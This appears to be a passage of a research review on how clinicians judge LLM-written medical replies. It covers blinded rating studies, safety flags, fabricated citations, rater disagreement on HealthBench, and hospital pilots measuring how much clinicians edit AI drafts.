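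In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that senior clinicians don't rate a reply highly just because it is long. They recruited six British diabetes specialists, each with at least ten years' experience since qualifying. The specialists and GPT-5.1, which used a library of guidelines, answered the same 144 patients' questions about glucose-monitor readings. Three specialists rated each reply without knowing who had written it, and nobody rated their own.

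GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4.37 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.58 for the specialists' replies. GPT-5.1's replies were also nearly three times as long, at 211 words against 73, but word count did not predict the overall ratings. Among the specialists' replies, empathy scores were about a quarter of a point lower for every additional 100 words.

This finding is limited because GPT-5.1's replies were almost all long and most of the specialists' were short, which left few replies of similar length to compare. The blinding was also weak. When raters guessed whether a person or the AI had written a reply, they were right 87.5% of the time, so their views about AI could have affected their scores.

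The safety ratings are more useful for judging acceptability. Specialists could flag a reply as needing revision before clinical use, or as unsafe:

| Safety rating | GPT-5.1's replies | Specialists' replies |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Minor concern, needs revision before use | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Major concern, unsafe advice | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Raters gave GPT-5.1 much higher marks for quality but flagged its replies for safety just as often as those from the other source. A developer who looked only at quality might therefore expect fewer safety problems than the specialists found. Flagging a reply is close to judging it unacceptable, and by that standard raters found replies from either source not ready to use in about one in ten ratings. GPT-5.1 had no further training for this study, so the result does not show whether preference training would reduce the number of flags.

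Raters agreed least about clinical accuracy. Agreement between individual raters was 0.09 for accuracy and 0.32 for empathy, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy was also among the criteria with the lowest agreement on MOOVE. A single clinician's accuracy rating is therefore weak evidence in either study, as is a vote based on that rating.

### Satisfied physicians and references that did not exist

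Clinicians may also be satisfied with an answer because they haven't checked it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five mid-level hospital physicians in Israel to submit questions about difficult cases from their own work. In the blinded stage, each physician rated answers to five questions. Each question had three answers from AI systems and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. Another researcher checked whether the cited sources existed.

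About 65% of the references from OpenAI's o1 model did not exist, while OpenEvidence, a system designed for medicine, made up none. Yet the physicians were about equally satisfied with the two systems, and their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the references. Both AI systems and the human researcher typically scored 4 out of 5 overall, although the physicians rated the human's answers somewhat higher for reliability and clarity.

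Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation, but in the blinded stage the physicians did not know which answers came from AI. A simpler explanation is that they didn't look up the references and so missed the false ones. The questionnaire covered the reliability, clarity, relevance and length of each answer, among other things, but not its sources.

The study did not measure whether the medical advice was correct, and an answer with invented references can still recommend the right treatment. It had only five physicians and 25 blinded answers from each system. But it shows that physicians can be satisfied with an answer containing many false statements they could have checked. Training a reward model on such ratings would not teach it to penalise invented references, and patients would be even less likely than physicians to notice them.

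### Preference can level off while knowledge still grows

If clinicians and AI judges respond quickly to a professional tone, a model in training could win their preference before it has learned much medicine. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*. They trained eight small open Qwen models further on German medical text, saving 18 versions of each. They measured each version's medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They also had GPT-5-mini compare the model's answers to 216 open questions with those of the original model.

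The preference results reached 90% of their improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, compared with 3.5 billion for medical knowledge. GPT-5-mini's separate ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped rising early, while its ratings for factual accuracy kept rising until the end. Doll and colleagues also measured the models' choice of words without an AI judge and found that it changed mostly early in training, which supports their view that the models learned to sound medical first.

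The difference in timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Only six models gave clear enough results on both measures, and preference levelled off first in five of them (p = 0.06). No clinicians took part, and the models were trained on medical text, not preference pairs. Clinicians might have detected the missing knowledge sooner than GPT-5-mini did.

If the same happened when a developer used an AI judge as the reward, the model would earn most of its reward for style before its knowledge caught up. Doll and colleagues suggest tracking knowledge separately during training. They also found that scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, followed medical knowledge more closely than preference did. Only the two models with the clearest knowledge gains ended with higher HealthBench scores than they started with.

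In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on medical questions and compared it with MedGemma, Google's own medical version. An AI judge preferred the new model in 58.6% of comparisons, and the new model scored higher on HealthBench (58.0% against 55.9%). But it scored lower on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (77.6% against 86.1%). A better HealthBench score therefore doesn't guarantee better medical knowledge, although exam questions test only part of what a clinician needs to know.

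Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Elhassan and colleagues, also compared their AI judge with 204 human raters from MOOVE. The judge was worse than clinicians at distinguishing between answers on harmlessness, and they advise against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. When clinicians on MOOVE saw a difference in safety between answers, they usually voted for the safer one. A developer who replaces their votes with an AI judge's could lose much of this information about safety.

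## The criteria reviewers apply, and how far seniority and role change the verdict

A clinician deciding whether to let a reply reach a patient weighs several qualities and may reject the reply for one serious fault. Published review frameworks list these qualities in detail but give less guidance on which faults should decide the verdict. There is little evidence on whether senior reviewers decide differently from junior ones.

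### What reviewers check

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies in which people judged medical language models. It sorts the qualities these studies measured into 17 dimensions under five headings, abbreviated as QUEST: the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, its expression, its safety, and users' trust in it.

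QUEST covers accuracy, completeness, clarity, empathy and harm, but it has no separate dimension for telling patients when to seek care or asking about facts missing from their question. HealthBench covers both, with groups of criteria on emergency referrals and on seeking context. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions from language models, includes escalation of care in its safety criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has a shared bank of 73 criteria that cover, among other things, fitting advice to the patient and complying with local rules.

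The table applies nine criteria from these frameworks to the woman whose ankles swelled on amlodipine. The failures are invented.

| Criterion | How a reply to her could fail |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Says the swelling means the drug isn't working, so she should double the dose |
| Warning signs | Never asks whether she is short of breath |
| Likelihood and severity of harm | Suggests she try her husband's water tablets |
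| When to seek care | Tells her to mention any breathlessness at her check-up in six weeks |
| Fit to the patient | Recommends ibuprofen for the aching, although her chart lists heart failure |
| Missing context | Assumes she takes no other medicines instead of asking |
| Clarity | Calls the problem "dose-dependent peripheral oedema" and doesn't explain it |
| Tone | Implies that she is making a fuss |
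| Scope | Tells her to switch to another prescription drug without speaking to her doctor |

A reply with no false statements can still be dangerous because of what it omits, so *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on 100 clinical cases, counts harm from leaving out an appropriate action as well as harm from recommending an inappropriate one. Specialists rated each of 4,249 possible actions an average of three times, using severity definitions from the World Health Organization. Under this method, a reply to the woman could lose marks both for recommending ibuprofen and for failing to ask about her breathing. Preference votes are a poor measure of omissions because neither answer loses a vote when both leave out the same warning.

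*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives graders a procedure for deciding how serious an error or omission in a clinical note is. An error is critical if the next clinician to read the note would plausibly act differently because of it. It is also critical if it removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning or a prompt for follow-up, even if it changes nothing in the patient's care today. Errors that only weaken the note as a record are graded as less serious.

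The safety-net test works well for patient messages too. Suppose a reply tells the woman to keep taking her tablets but leaves out "call us at once if you become breathless". She would take the tablets today either way, but she might wait too long to call if her heart failure got worse. The procedure's tie-break rule is less suitable. Graders who are torn between two grades must choose the less serious one, which stops the study from exaggerating severity. A clinic checking replies before patients read them would be safer choosing the more serious one.

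QUEST's last heading, trust and confidence, includes user satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor guide to acceptability, since the physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study were satisfied with answers full of invented references.

### Which faults are enough to reject a reply

A reviewer can reject a reply for a single fault, whatever its merits, or weigh the fault against them. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, does both. It adds points for useful content and subtracts points for errors, but any critical safety error sets the whole score to zero. Under the invented rubric for the amlodipine case, answer C scored 0.70 even though it told the woman that the swelling was harmless, while answer D, which was safe but incomplete, scored 0.60. If GAPS treated C's false reassurance as a critical error, C would score 0 and rank below D.

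AI Consilium uses a narrower rule that limits the mark for the possible diagnoses, the conclusion or the treatment plan to 1 if that part is based on a critical factual error, even if the writing is clear and well organised.

Even a safety standard that senior clinicians helped to write can contain few absolute vetoes. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) sets out 17 safety measures for situations that could kill or severely disable a patient. Its expert committee, which included seven senior clinicians, scored about 85% of the measures on a graded scale and kept pass-or-fail marking for clear contraindications, where a patient must not have the treatment at all. Most risks depend on the patient's test results and other circumstances. Ibuprofen for aching ankles, for example, might be fine for a healthy 30-year-old but not for a woman with heart failure.

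Under rules like these, a missed emergency or a false claim that changes the treatment would be enough to reject a reply. Reviewers can usually weigh minor faults in clarity, tone and completeness against the reply's strengths, especially if a clinician will edit the draft. How much fit to the patient, missing context and scope matter depends on the case. Failing to ask about other medicines could be fatal when the question is about blood thinners but hardly matters when it is about sunscreen. Even poor clarity can justify rejection if a patient reading the reply alone might take the wrong dose.

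A small test of a heart-advice model gives an idea of how a clinician weighs harm in practice. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), one practising clinician reviewed 56 answers from a model trained on rubric rewards. The clinician judged both whether each answer was acceptable and how much harm it could do if someone acted on it without further clinical input:

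| Acceptability | Answers | Possible harm | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 34 | None or minor | 35 |
| Acceptable with minor issues | 9 | More than minor, but not serious | 13 |
| Not acceptable | 13 | Serious or life-threatening | 8 |

The clinician accepted 43 of the 56 answers, allowing for minor issues, but thought that 21 carried more than a minor risk of harm. At least eight answers must therefore belong to both groups. The clinician did not reject every answer that carried an appreciable risk, perhaps because the acceptability question left room for a professional to check the advice. Of the 13 unacceptable answers, at least five had faults that fell short of serious harm.

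This is closer to a verdict on acceptability than the ratings of most other trained models. But the reward came from rubrics rather than physicians' choices, and only one clinician took part. The sample is also small, so the 14% figure (8 of 56 answers) has a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 26%.

### Why reviewers should write down their reasons

Fixed criteria mainly catch errors that someone anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted known errors into medical answers, including answers to 500 HealthBench questions, and checked whether rubric grading caught them. The grading could miss clinically important false claims, particularly those the rubric's writer could not have foreseen. Adding criteria for the missed errors helped, but the new criteria also flagged the original answers, so it is hard to tell how much the grading improved. Inserted errors may also differ from the errors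 models make on their own.

Open comments can expose a fault that no criterion mentions, as when CLR-voyance described the wrong patient. In a sound qualitative review, each clinician reads the reply alone, with the patient's question and chart, decides whether to accept it before hearing anyone else's view, and then writes down the reason. A developer learns much more from "Reject: doesn't ask about breathing, and she has heart failure" than from a 2 out of 5.

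Two people independently sort the reviewers' comments into themes, a step called coding. One might label a comment "missed warning sign" and the other might label the same comment "ignored the chart", so they compare labels, agree on definitions and go through the comments again. The counts for each theme show the developer which faults are common, though a single comment about a dangerous dose may matter more than 50 about tone.

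Finally, in adjudication, the clinicians discuss the replies they disagree on, or another clinician decides. The study should keep the original verdicts as well as the final ones, because a reply that one of two cardiologists would refuse to send is riskier than one that both accept immediately.

Tam and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for scoring. Reviewers train on written guidelines, rate a small batch and discuss their differences. The organisers then revise the guidelines, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers agree well enough, for example with a kappa of 0.7. In an imagined hospital project, seven reviewers get two hours of training, practise on ten outputs and then spend two weeks on the full set. Tam and colleagues suggest reviewing at least 130 outputs for clinical uses. If none of the 130 failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of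 three.

The kappa target can mislead when failures are rare. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* covers 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about blood vessels and surgery. Reviewers gave the same clinical-risk score to 98.2% of the answers, differing on only two. Kappa was still only 0.49 because nearly all the answers had the same score, and its confidence interval ran from about zero to 1. A team aiming for 0.7 might keep rewriting its guidelines to fix two disagreements. The study handled this well by reporting the agreement measured before adjudication. It also had an anaesthetist rate 25 answers blind and publish a written reason for each rating.

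### How often studies review answers this way

Many studies fall short of these standards. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 (29%) reported that reviewers didn't know the source of the answers, and 80 didn't report either way. Few described a checklist for reviewers. Studies of answers to patients' questions had a median of three reviewers and 50 answers. Even if reviewers had accepted all 50 answers, the true rate of unacceptable answers could have been nearly 6%.

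That review dates from 2024, but a more recent one, *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, found similar gaps. Of the 24 studies it covers, ten reported a statistic for agreement between reviewers, five described only a discussion or adjudication, and nine reported neither.

Projects that train models on preferences or rubrics mostly publish scores and win rates. CLR-voyance is an exception, because its physicians also recorded their complaints. Even *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, which presents a framework designed for expert review and tested on John Snow Labs' own medical models, only suggests that future studies analyze reviewers' written feedback in a structured way.

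Hiding which model wrote an answer can also hide evidence that reviewers need. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* compared five models on bone stress injuries, using a panel of five specialists who each had at least 15 years' experience. The researchers removed the reference lists from the answers so that the specialists would not recognise the models. This made the comparison fairer, but the specialists could no longer tell if a model had invented its sources.

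### Why physicians disagree about the same answer

HealthBench provides the largest public set of physicians' judgements on AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Nearly every combination of answer and criterion was judged by two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone would produce about 65% agreement because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met.

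Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in these judgements into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others across the board |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Particular case | 81.8% | Everything else about this answer, this criterion and this physician |

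The 81.8% describes variation in the judgements, not the share of disagreement that comes from difficult cases. Some of that variation arises because good answers pass and bad ones fail. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that a little over a quarter of the 81.8% reflects differences between answers on which physicians agreed. Most of the rest comes from physicians judging the same answer differently.

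Some of these differences may be random, since a tired physician might mark the same answer differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas can't estimate how much, because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information is one of the few identifiable causes of disagreement. A separate process had already labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the facts were complete but medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01).

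If doctors can't see the chart of a woman with swollen ankles, they may disagree about a reassuring reply, because one may assume that her heart is healthy while another worries about heart failure. If both know that she has heart failure, they will probably both reject the reply. When the medical evidence itself is unsettled, doctors may easily agree that a good reply should say so.

The criteria may also contribute to the effect. Physicians disagreed most about whether an answer had asked for the context it needed (30.0%), which matters most when information is missing. They disagreed next most about emergency referrals (25.8%). A single physician's judgement is therefore unreliable on both criteria, which are important for a patient reading alone.

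Giving reviewers the patient's chart should help but won't remove most disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and answer length and the wording of the criterion explained little more. A clinic therefore can't rely on a simple rule to pick out the replies that need a second opinion.

### How specialty, workplace and the patient's view matter

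In their analysis of HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when judging cases in their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. By contrast, the surgeons and family doctors who evaluated CLR-voyance's answers gave very different verdicts, although they judged different cases.

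A doctor's workplace may also affect which qualities matter most. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of Chinese Dermatologists for Large Language Model Responses*, surveyed 1,247 dermatologists, 86% of them attending physicians or above. The dermatologists rated the importance of five qualities and could call only one of them "very important":

| Quality | Dermatologists who called it "very important" |
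|---|---|
| Accuracy | 635 |
| Comprehensiveness | 50 |
| Traceability (citing sources) | 46 |
| Conciseness | 41 |
| Logicality | 33 |

The other 442 gave no quality the top rating. Priorities differed by hospital level (p = 0.001), and dermatologists in primary hospitals, the lowest level, were more likely to put traceability first. They may have fewer colleagues to ask and so want a source they can check. But the test appears to cover only the 170 dermatologists who put a quality other than accuracy first. Only 62 of all those surveyed worked in primary hospitals, so the result probably depends on a few people.

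Priorities did not differ significantly by professional title (p = 0.13). The test appears to leave out accuracy, so it can't show whether chief physicians care more about accuracy than residents do.

The dermatologists' votes also differed from what they said they valued. They compared five models' answers to questions about psoriasis and most often chose ChatGPT-4o, which received 656 votes on treatment. Kimi.ai, another general-purpose model, received 264, even though the experts who reviewed the answers for the study praised its accuracy and found that it alone cited sources. Yang and colleagues think ChatGPT-4o's fluent, concise style appealed to people filling in an online survey. Asking doctors for their criteria is therefore a poor way to predict which answers they will choose.

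In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, users reported that they could understand 84.1% of responses, but an AI judge rated only 21.9% fully ready for patients. Two rheumatologists agreed closely with each other on readiness and were considerably more lenient than the AI judge. A clinic needs both patients and clinicians to review replies, because patients usually can't tell when a warning is missing and clinicians may overestimate how much patients will understand.

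### Whether senior reviewers are stricter

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank three replies to questions from an online medical forum. One reply came from a verified physician on the forum, one from GPT-4.0 and one from Meta AI. A rank of 1 was the best.

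Participants ranked GPT-4.0's replies best, with an average rank of 1.63, followed by Meta AI's at 1.83 and the forum physicians' at 2.53. More than half of the participants had been in practice for less than five years. The nine with more than 15 years in practice also preferred AI, giving its replies an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.62 for the physicians' replies. Each participant ranked replies to three questions, so these nine contributed about 27 rankings. Brooks and colleagues did not test whether experience made a difference, because the groups were too small.

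A larger survey of this type still couldn't show whether senior physicians are stricter, because rankings, like pairwise choices, don't capture differences in strictness. Brooks and colleagues suggest that physicians can consider AI replies clinically acceptable, but the rankings show only that participants preferred these replies to volunteers' forum posts. A doctor answering her own patient with access to the chart might have written a better reply.

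Judgements about errors are more informative. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators at different levels of expertise compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. They chose the better answer in each pair and also marked whether each answer contained wrong information:

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in physicians' answers | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers |
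|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The evaluators made nearly identical choices, but the expert found errors in three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did. A reward model trained on the beginner's choices would be almost the same as one trained on the expert's, even though the expert would probably have stopped more answers from reaching patients.

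The expert flagged the most errors, but the number flagged did not rise steadily with experience, since the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. With so few evaluators, the results may reflect individual differences more than expertise. On HealthBench, the physicians' 2.4% share of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they mark a criterion as met, so gaps of around 9 points between two randomly chosen physicians would be common. The gap between the expert and the beginner in the share of answers flagged was not much larger, at 10 to 11 points.

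The small share for individual physicians doesn't rule out an effect of seniority either. If half of the HealthBench physicians were senior and half junior, and seniority explained all the differences in their general strictness, the two groups could differ by as much as 13 points. Borgohain and Mariathas did not examine seniority, so the true gap could be anywhere from nothing to several points.

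Other studies don't isolate the effect of seniority, because the bone injury panel was entirely senior, and SafeMed-R1's senior panel and its mostly junior auditors judged different material. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that senior reviewers are stricter, but it also gives no good reason to assume that junior reviewers can replace them.

A direct test would have senior and junior clinicians independently accept or reject the same replies, with the same charts, and write down their reasons. If clinicians' strictness varied as much as it did on HealthBench, the test would need about 27 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, even if each reviewed a very large number of replies.

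## Drafted replies to patients in hospital use

When an AI system drafts replies in a hospital's messaging software, a clinician can send each draft she opens as it is, edit it or discard it, and she knows that a particular patient will read whatever she sends. Her decisions are therefore better evidence of acceptability than ratings given in a study, although hospital records usually omit the reasons for them. So far, such decisions provide little evidence about reward models trained on physician preferences, because none of the drafting systems in the main studies is known to have been trained on physicians' choices between answers.

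### What sending, editing and discarding show

A clinician who sends a draft unchanged may only have skimmed it, and the amount of editing doesn't reliably show how good a draft was. For example, if a draft tells a woman with heart failure to keep taking her amlodipine, a doctor who knows about her condition can reverse the advice by changing "keep" to "stop". Another doctor might leave the advice alone but rewrite the greeting and sign-off because they sound stiff. Edit distance, a common measure that counts the changes between a draft and the final reply, would make the second draft look worse. A clinician may also discard a good draft because she has decided to phone the patient.

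Studies differ in what they count as an acceptable draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes studies that assessed whether clinicians could send the draft directly, use it as a starting point, or use it to improve their final reply. A draft that omits a needed question about breathlessness could still be usable as a starting point or to improve the final reply, but it should not be judged fit to send directly.

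### The first hospital pilots

In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 drafted replies for clinicians at Stanford for five weeks through Epic's software. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft" instead of "start blank reply". This measure would include a draft that the clinician then deleted entirely, but not one she read and took advice from while typing her own reply.

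On average, the 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them. This average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Across all replies for which a draft was available, clinicians started from the draft about 14% of the time.

Use of the drafts varied widely by role. In primary care, the eight clinical pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and advanced practice practitioners (such as nurse practitioners) used 15% of theirs. All the physicians were attendings, but the results combine them with the advanced practice practitioners, so the pilot doesn't show how often senior doctors used the drafts.

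The drafts saved no measurable time, but clinicians reported less mental workload and exhaustion after using them. This improvement is uncertain because the pilot had no comparison group and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* (Zhang, Torkpour and colleagues, 2026) lists a robotic tone, wordiness and irrelevant content among the common complaints at Stanford.

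*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) reports that 122 physicians in San Diego spent longer reading messages when they had AI drafts. They took about as long to reply as they did without drafts, and their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending.

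### What attending oncologists kept and changed

A simulation from the same period gives more information about why a senior doctor might reject a draft. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues gave six attending radiation oncologists invented questions from cancer patients, written by GPT-4 and corrected by an oncologist. The six first replied as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's replies, without being told who had written them, until they considered the replies clinically acceptable to send.

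The oncologists also judged the risk of sending drafts unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear, while incorrect medical facts were a smaller issue.

The paper's main text describes the drafts as "generally acceptable" but gives no percentage. *Large Language Models Show Promise for Streamlining Physician Workflows* (Pennic, 2024), a trade-press report on the study, states that doctors considered over 80% of the drafts safe and that nearly 60% "of these" needed no editing. If the 60% applies only to the safe drafts, the oncologists would have sent about half of all the drafts unchanged.

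Even the edited replies stayed close to the drafts in length and content. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words and the edited versions 160, while the replies the oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34. In their own replies, the oncologists also more often told patients to come in for an examination or described what the doctor would do next. Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever one reads first. Anchoring seems the more likely explanation because the oncologists did not know the source of the drafts, and a colleague's draft might have had the same effect.

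The oncologists agreed far more about what to include when they edited drafts (kappa 0.52) than when they wrote their own replies (0.10). This doesn't show that the drafts improved the replies, because two doctors who leave the same mistake in a draft would also agree. A hospital might still welcome the consistency.

### Training on the replies clinicians sent

Liu, McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, tried to make drafts more like local clinicians' own replies. They built CLAIR-Short by supervised fine-tuning on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and replies. For a second model, CLAIR-Long, they added 5,000 questions from an online medical service, with doctors' answers that ChatGPT had rewritten to be longer and more empathetic.

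Four primary care physicians, with an average of 11 years in practice, rated replies to ten questions without knowing the source. They tended to disagree that CLAIR-Short's replies would be useful templates for their own. They were neutral about CLAIR-Long's replies and more positive about ChatGPT's.

The physicians also tended to disagree that the real clinicians' replies would be useful. Many of these replies depended on something the clinician had done, such as "Refill for Flexeril sent to your pharmacy", so a reply can be good enough for that clinician to send but a poor draft for another. CLAIR's ten questions are too few to show how often its drafts would be unsafe, and its underlying model dates from 2023.

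### Dartmouth's estimate of editing

The most detailed recent attempt to measure how much clinicians would edit comes from Dartmouth. Seegmiller and colleagues began with 610,000 portal messages from primary care at a rural academic hospital system. From these they assembled 146,000 exchanges, each with a patient's message, the clinician's reply and a summary of the patient's chart. They used nearly all of the exchanges for training and built three test sets:

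| Test set | Size | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal replies | 300 | Four primary care nurses, asked what they would write with unlimited time |
| Public set, with partly synthetic messages | 100 | A primary care doctor with more than 15 years' experience |
| Everyday replies | 300 | 196 clinicians during normal work |

To describe what goes into a good reply, the team interviewed clinicians and coded real replies sentence by sentence. They settled on eight themes:

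- empathy
- questions about symptoms
- questions about medication
- medical assessment
- treatment plans and instructions
- logistics, such as scheduling
- coordination of care
- contingency plans, such as what to do if symptoms get worse

The hospital did not use AI drafts with patients, so no clinician edited one. The team's estimate relies on a fine-tuned language model that checks whether each sentence in the clinician's own reply has a match in the AI draft. On 50 test examples, the model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

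Suppose a clinician's reply to the woman on amlodipine has four sentences. It sympathises, asks about breathlessness, tells her to keep taking the tablets and promises a call. The AI draft has eight sentences, and two of them match the clinician's. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete six. The resulting score, called edit-F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D} = \frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 2 + 2 + 6} = 0.33$$

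where $M$ is the number of matches, $A$ the additions and $D$ the deletions. A score of 1 means that the draft needs no changes.

Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret 0.33 as a 33% reduction in editing, but that doesn't mean a third less work. The clinician in the example writes two sentences instead of four, but she also has to read eight and delete six. The score also gives every sentence equal weight, so leaving out the question about breathlessness lowers it as much as leaving out the sympathy.

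### How much prompting and training helped

The team tested several ways of adapting three small open models. The simplest was a prompt listing the eight themes. Another put five similar past exchanges in the prompt. They also applied supervised fine-tuning on the training exchanges, then DPO.

TADPOLE, a DPO method, used 8,000 preference pairs. The fine-tuned model wrote a reply, and a larger language model then wrote an improved version with more of one theme and a worse version with less of it. In the main set-up, training favoured the improved version. No physician chose between the answers, but clinicians helped to define the themes, so their judgement influenced the training only indirectly.

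These are the average edit-F1 scores for the three small models:

| Method | Ideal replies | Public set | Everyday replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Prompt listing the themes | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Similar past exchanges in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning made the drafts more like clinicians' replies. Adding DPO brought them slightly closer on the public set but no closer on everyday replies, probably because the preference pairs rewarded themes from an ideal reply that busy clinicians often leave out.

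The study's main result, a 25–26% reduction in editing, comes from the best systems on the public set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 with the themes in its prompt, and the best small model trained with DPO scored 0.25. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of each draft matched the clinician's reply. If the clinician's reply had seven sentences, a typical draft would have 15, of which she could keep three. She would have to delete the other 12 and write four more.

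Most of the reduction didn't depend on adapting the models. Without the list of themes, Gemini scored 0.23 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.25. Adding the themes lowered Claude's score to 0.22, even though its drafts then matched the clinicians' choice of themes more often. The study trained its models on replies from clinicians across the hospital system and did not adapt them to individual physicians, though Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), attributes the 26% to such adaptation.

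In the same account, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts would help substantially only if physicians edited less than 30% of the content. He says that writing from scratch might be quicker if they had to edit 75%. About 80% of the content in Gemini's drafts was unmatched, which exceeds both figures. Burdick also says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but the study did not measure time.

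### Drafts that answered when they should have asked

In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

The same problem appeared across the three test sets. The table shows how often replies included each theme, with the models' figures averaged over the three small models:

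| Theme | Clinicians | No adaptation | Themes in prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% | 28% |
| Treatment plan or instructions | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% | 31% |

Without adaptation, the models explained and recommended treatment far more often than clinicians did, and they hardly ever asked for more information. A clinician might accept such a draft if the patient's message already contains the relevant facts. If facts are missing, she can't fix the draft by deleting a few sentences, because she has to notice for herself what the draft should have asked.

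Fine-tuning on real replies stopped much of the unwanted advice but did not teach the models to ask questions, probably because the replies in the training data rarely asked any. In the everyday test set, only 5% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 2% about medication. The figures were 23% and 9% in the ideal replies, and both were 79% in the public set.

Some of this gap may come from how the team collected the ideal replies. Clinicians filled in a form with a separate box for each theme, which could have prompted them to ask questions they would normally skip. The public set's partly synthetic messages may also have called for more questions. But if clinicians leave out useful questions when they are busy, a model trained on their sent replies will learn to leave them out too. DPO helped with this problem, although it barely changed the overall editing score. That score may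 understate the benefit to patients, because one good question can matter more than several matching sentences.

### What it means that clinicians differ

Seegmiller and colleagues also had a primary care physician with more than 15 years' experience and two nurses with at least five answer the same 40 messages. When the team treated one clinician's reply as a draft of another's, the average edit-F1 was 0.24. By this measure, the best AI drafts needed no more editing than a colleague's reply.

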